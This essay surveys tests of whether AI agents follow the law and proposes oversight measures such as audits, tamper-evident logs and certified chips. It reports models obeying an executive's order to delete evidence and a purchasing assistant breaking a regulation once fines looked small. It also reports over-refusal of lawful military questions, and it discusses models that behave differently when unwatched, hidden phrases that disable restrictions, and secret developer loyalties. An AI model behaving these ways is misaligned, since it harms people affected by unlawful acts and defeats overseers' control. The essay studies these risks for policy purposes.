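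*WARBENCH* (2026) scored models' compliance with the law of armed conflict across 136 military scenarios, with results ranging from 31 percent for a small Llama model to 92 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Refusal rates were a poor guide to compliance. Claude refused only 8.1 percent of requests, and no model refused any scenario set in post-Soviet Eurasia, although those scenarios were as violent as the others. The better models still sometimes misjudged proportionality, the standard that weighs civilian harm against military gain, and building that standard into software does not make it clearer.

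Models often refuse requests that are openly illegal, but legality can depend on facts outside the instruction. Selling shares, for example, is normally legal but may be a crime during a secret investigation. *Evaluating Contextual Illegality* tested models on four corporate scenarios of this kind. The best models consistently carried out lawful requests and refused unlawful ones, but results varied widely between models and scenarios.

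In a harsher test, the agent cannot complete its task without breaking the law. Aithos built such a test, called LARA, which simulates a workplace and gives the agent tools such as email and customer records. Another AI model plays the user, and a panel of AI judges rules on what the agent did. In ten scenarios based on the EU's AI Act or its data protection law, 18 leading models complied in 14 to 56 percent of cases, according to *Frontier agents don't comply with standards, even when instructed to*. Ordinary work seldom forces such a choice, so these figures don't show how often agents break the law in practice. But they are relevant to how an agent might respond if an official ordered it to do something illegal.

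Some models seem more likely to break the law when someone in authority tells them to. Gentic.news describes a McGill University test in which a chief executive who had apparently harmed an employee ordered an AI system to delete the evidence. Researchers ran the scenario ten times on each of 16 models. Twelve obeyed the order at least half the time, and seven obeyed it every time.

An example in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) closely matches the description of an AI henchman. An AI purchasing assistant first recommended a certified supplier, as a regulation required. After learning that audits were rare and the fine was only $2,400, it recommended the cheapest uncertified one.

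Models also refuse questions they should answer. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) tested them with questions about lawful military conduct, so every refusal was an error. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 refused almost none, while DeepSeek R1 refused questions in nine categories. Some smaller models appeared to react to words such as "engage" or "hostile intent" and to ignore the rules of engagement in the question.

Developers have since replaced most of these models, and newer ones may do better. The wide spread in scores between models tested at the same time is probably more informative than any single score. It suggests that legal compliance depends on how a developer trains a model, and that buyers who don't test for compliance may get a model that lacks it.

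### Proving that an agent obeys

O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan suggest that Congress fund government AI agents only if agencies first prove, by a specified method, that the agents follow the law. An auditor could check for a passing score as easily as for a signed weapons review. Congress could also require a new test after each major update.

The required score would need to be set carefully, because an official could reword an unlawful order until the agent obeyed. If an agent refused 99 percent of such orders and each attempt were independent, an official who made 100 attempts would have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. A test should therefore include repeated attempts, and the agent should report them.

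O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan point out that an AI agent that passes a test may still behave differently when nobody is watching, or may contain a hidden phrase that turns off its restrictions. Inspectors could reduce this risk by sending realistic but fake unlawful orders to agents already in service, much as airport security agencies test their screeners with fake weapons.

Tamper-evident logs would help after deployment. The system would record each order, the legal opinion behind it, the agent's response and any override. As in the proposal for verifying drone attacks, cryptographic hashes would reveal tampering. Each entry would include a hash of the previous one, so the hashes would no longer match if anyone altered or deleted an entry. If the agency sent the latest hash to a court every hour, it could not secretly rewrite older entries.

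Auditors outside the agency, with security clearances, must still read the log. They would need to examine the orders an agent accepted as well as those it refused, because the most serious failure is an unlawful order that the agent accepted without flagging it. They would also need to see secret legal opinions. Inspectors general already have much of this access, but President Trump's dismissals in 2025 showed how vulnerable they are to removal. The Government Accountability Office would be more independent because it works for Congress, though the executive branch controls most clearances and could delay its access.

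An agency could avoid all these checks by running an untested agent on a separate computer. O'Keefe and colleagues propose that government AI agents refuse to work with uncertified ones, and that Congress require government AI to run on chips that accept only certified agents. They also suggest letting courts cancel official decisions made by AI henchmen and letting people sue the federal government for harm such agents cause. In the prison example, a similar right to sue the state would give the prisoner a remedy.

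### The power of whoever trains the system

A company that trains a model to refuse unlawful orders also decides, in practice, which orders the model will treat as unlawful. This power resembles the supplier veto that the Pentagon objected to in its dispute with Anthropic, except that the refusal would be automatic and might affect every agency at once. A dishonest developer could do more harm by giving the model a secret loyalty, a risk that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn about. Such a model would appear to obey the law until its developer needed it to do something else.

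O'Keefe and colleagues reply that somebody has to choose a model's limits, and that law is a more legitimate source than a company's own values because elected legislators write statutes and courts settle disputes about their meaning. They cite the 2024 controversy over Google's Gemini, which produced racially diverse pictures of German soldiers from 1943 because of how Google had tuned it. Congress could reduce developers' discretion further by listing the laws an agent must follow and approving the tests for compliance.

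This answers the objection about values better than the one about secret loyalties, which a developer could hide from the tests. Buying models from several companies would help, since a secret loyalty in one would be unlikely to appear in the others. It would also restore some of the independence that a large human workforce provides. Auditors could inspect training records too, but they cannot reliably prove that a model has no secret loyalties.

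Removing a model's refusals would still leave power concentrated, in the hands of whoever issues its orders. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said he would go to jail before following an unconstitutional order, according to *The Dictatorship Eval*. That promise would offer little protection if the government already had a model that followed such orders without him.

A law-following model should be compatible with "any lawful use", since it would refuse only what the law forbids. But it could refuse a task the Pentagon considers lawful, and under the D.C. Circuit's September ruling the Pentagon could treat its trained refusals as manipulation. Unless Congress requires these refusals, a company that builds them into a military model risks being blacklisted.
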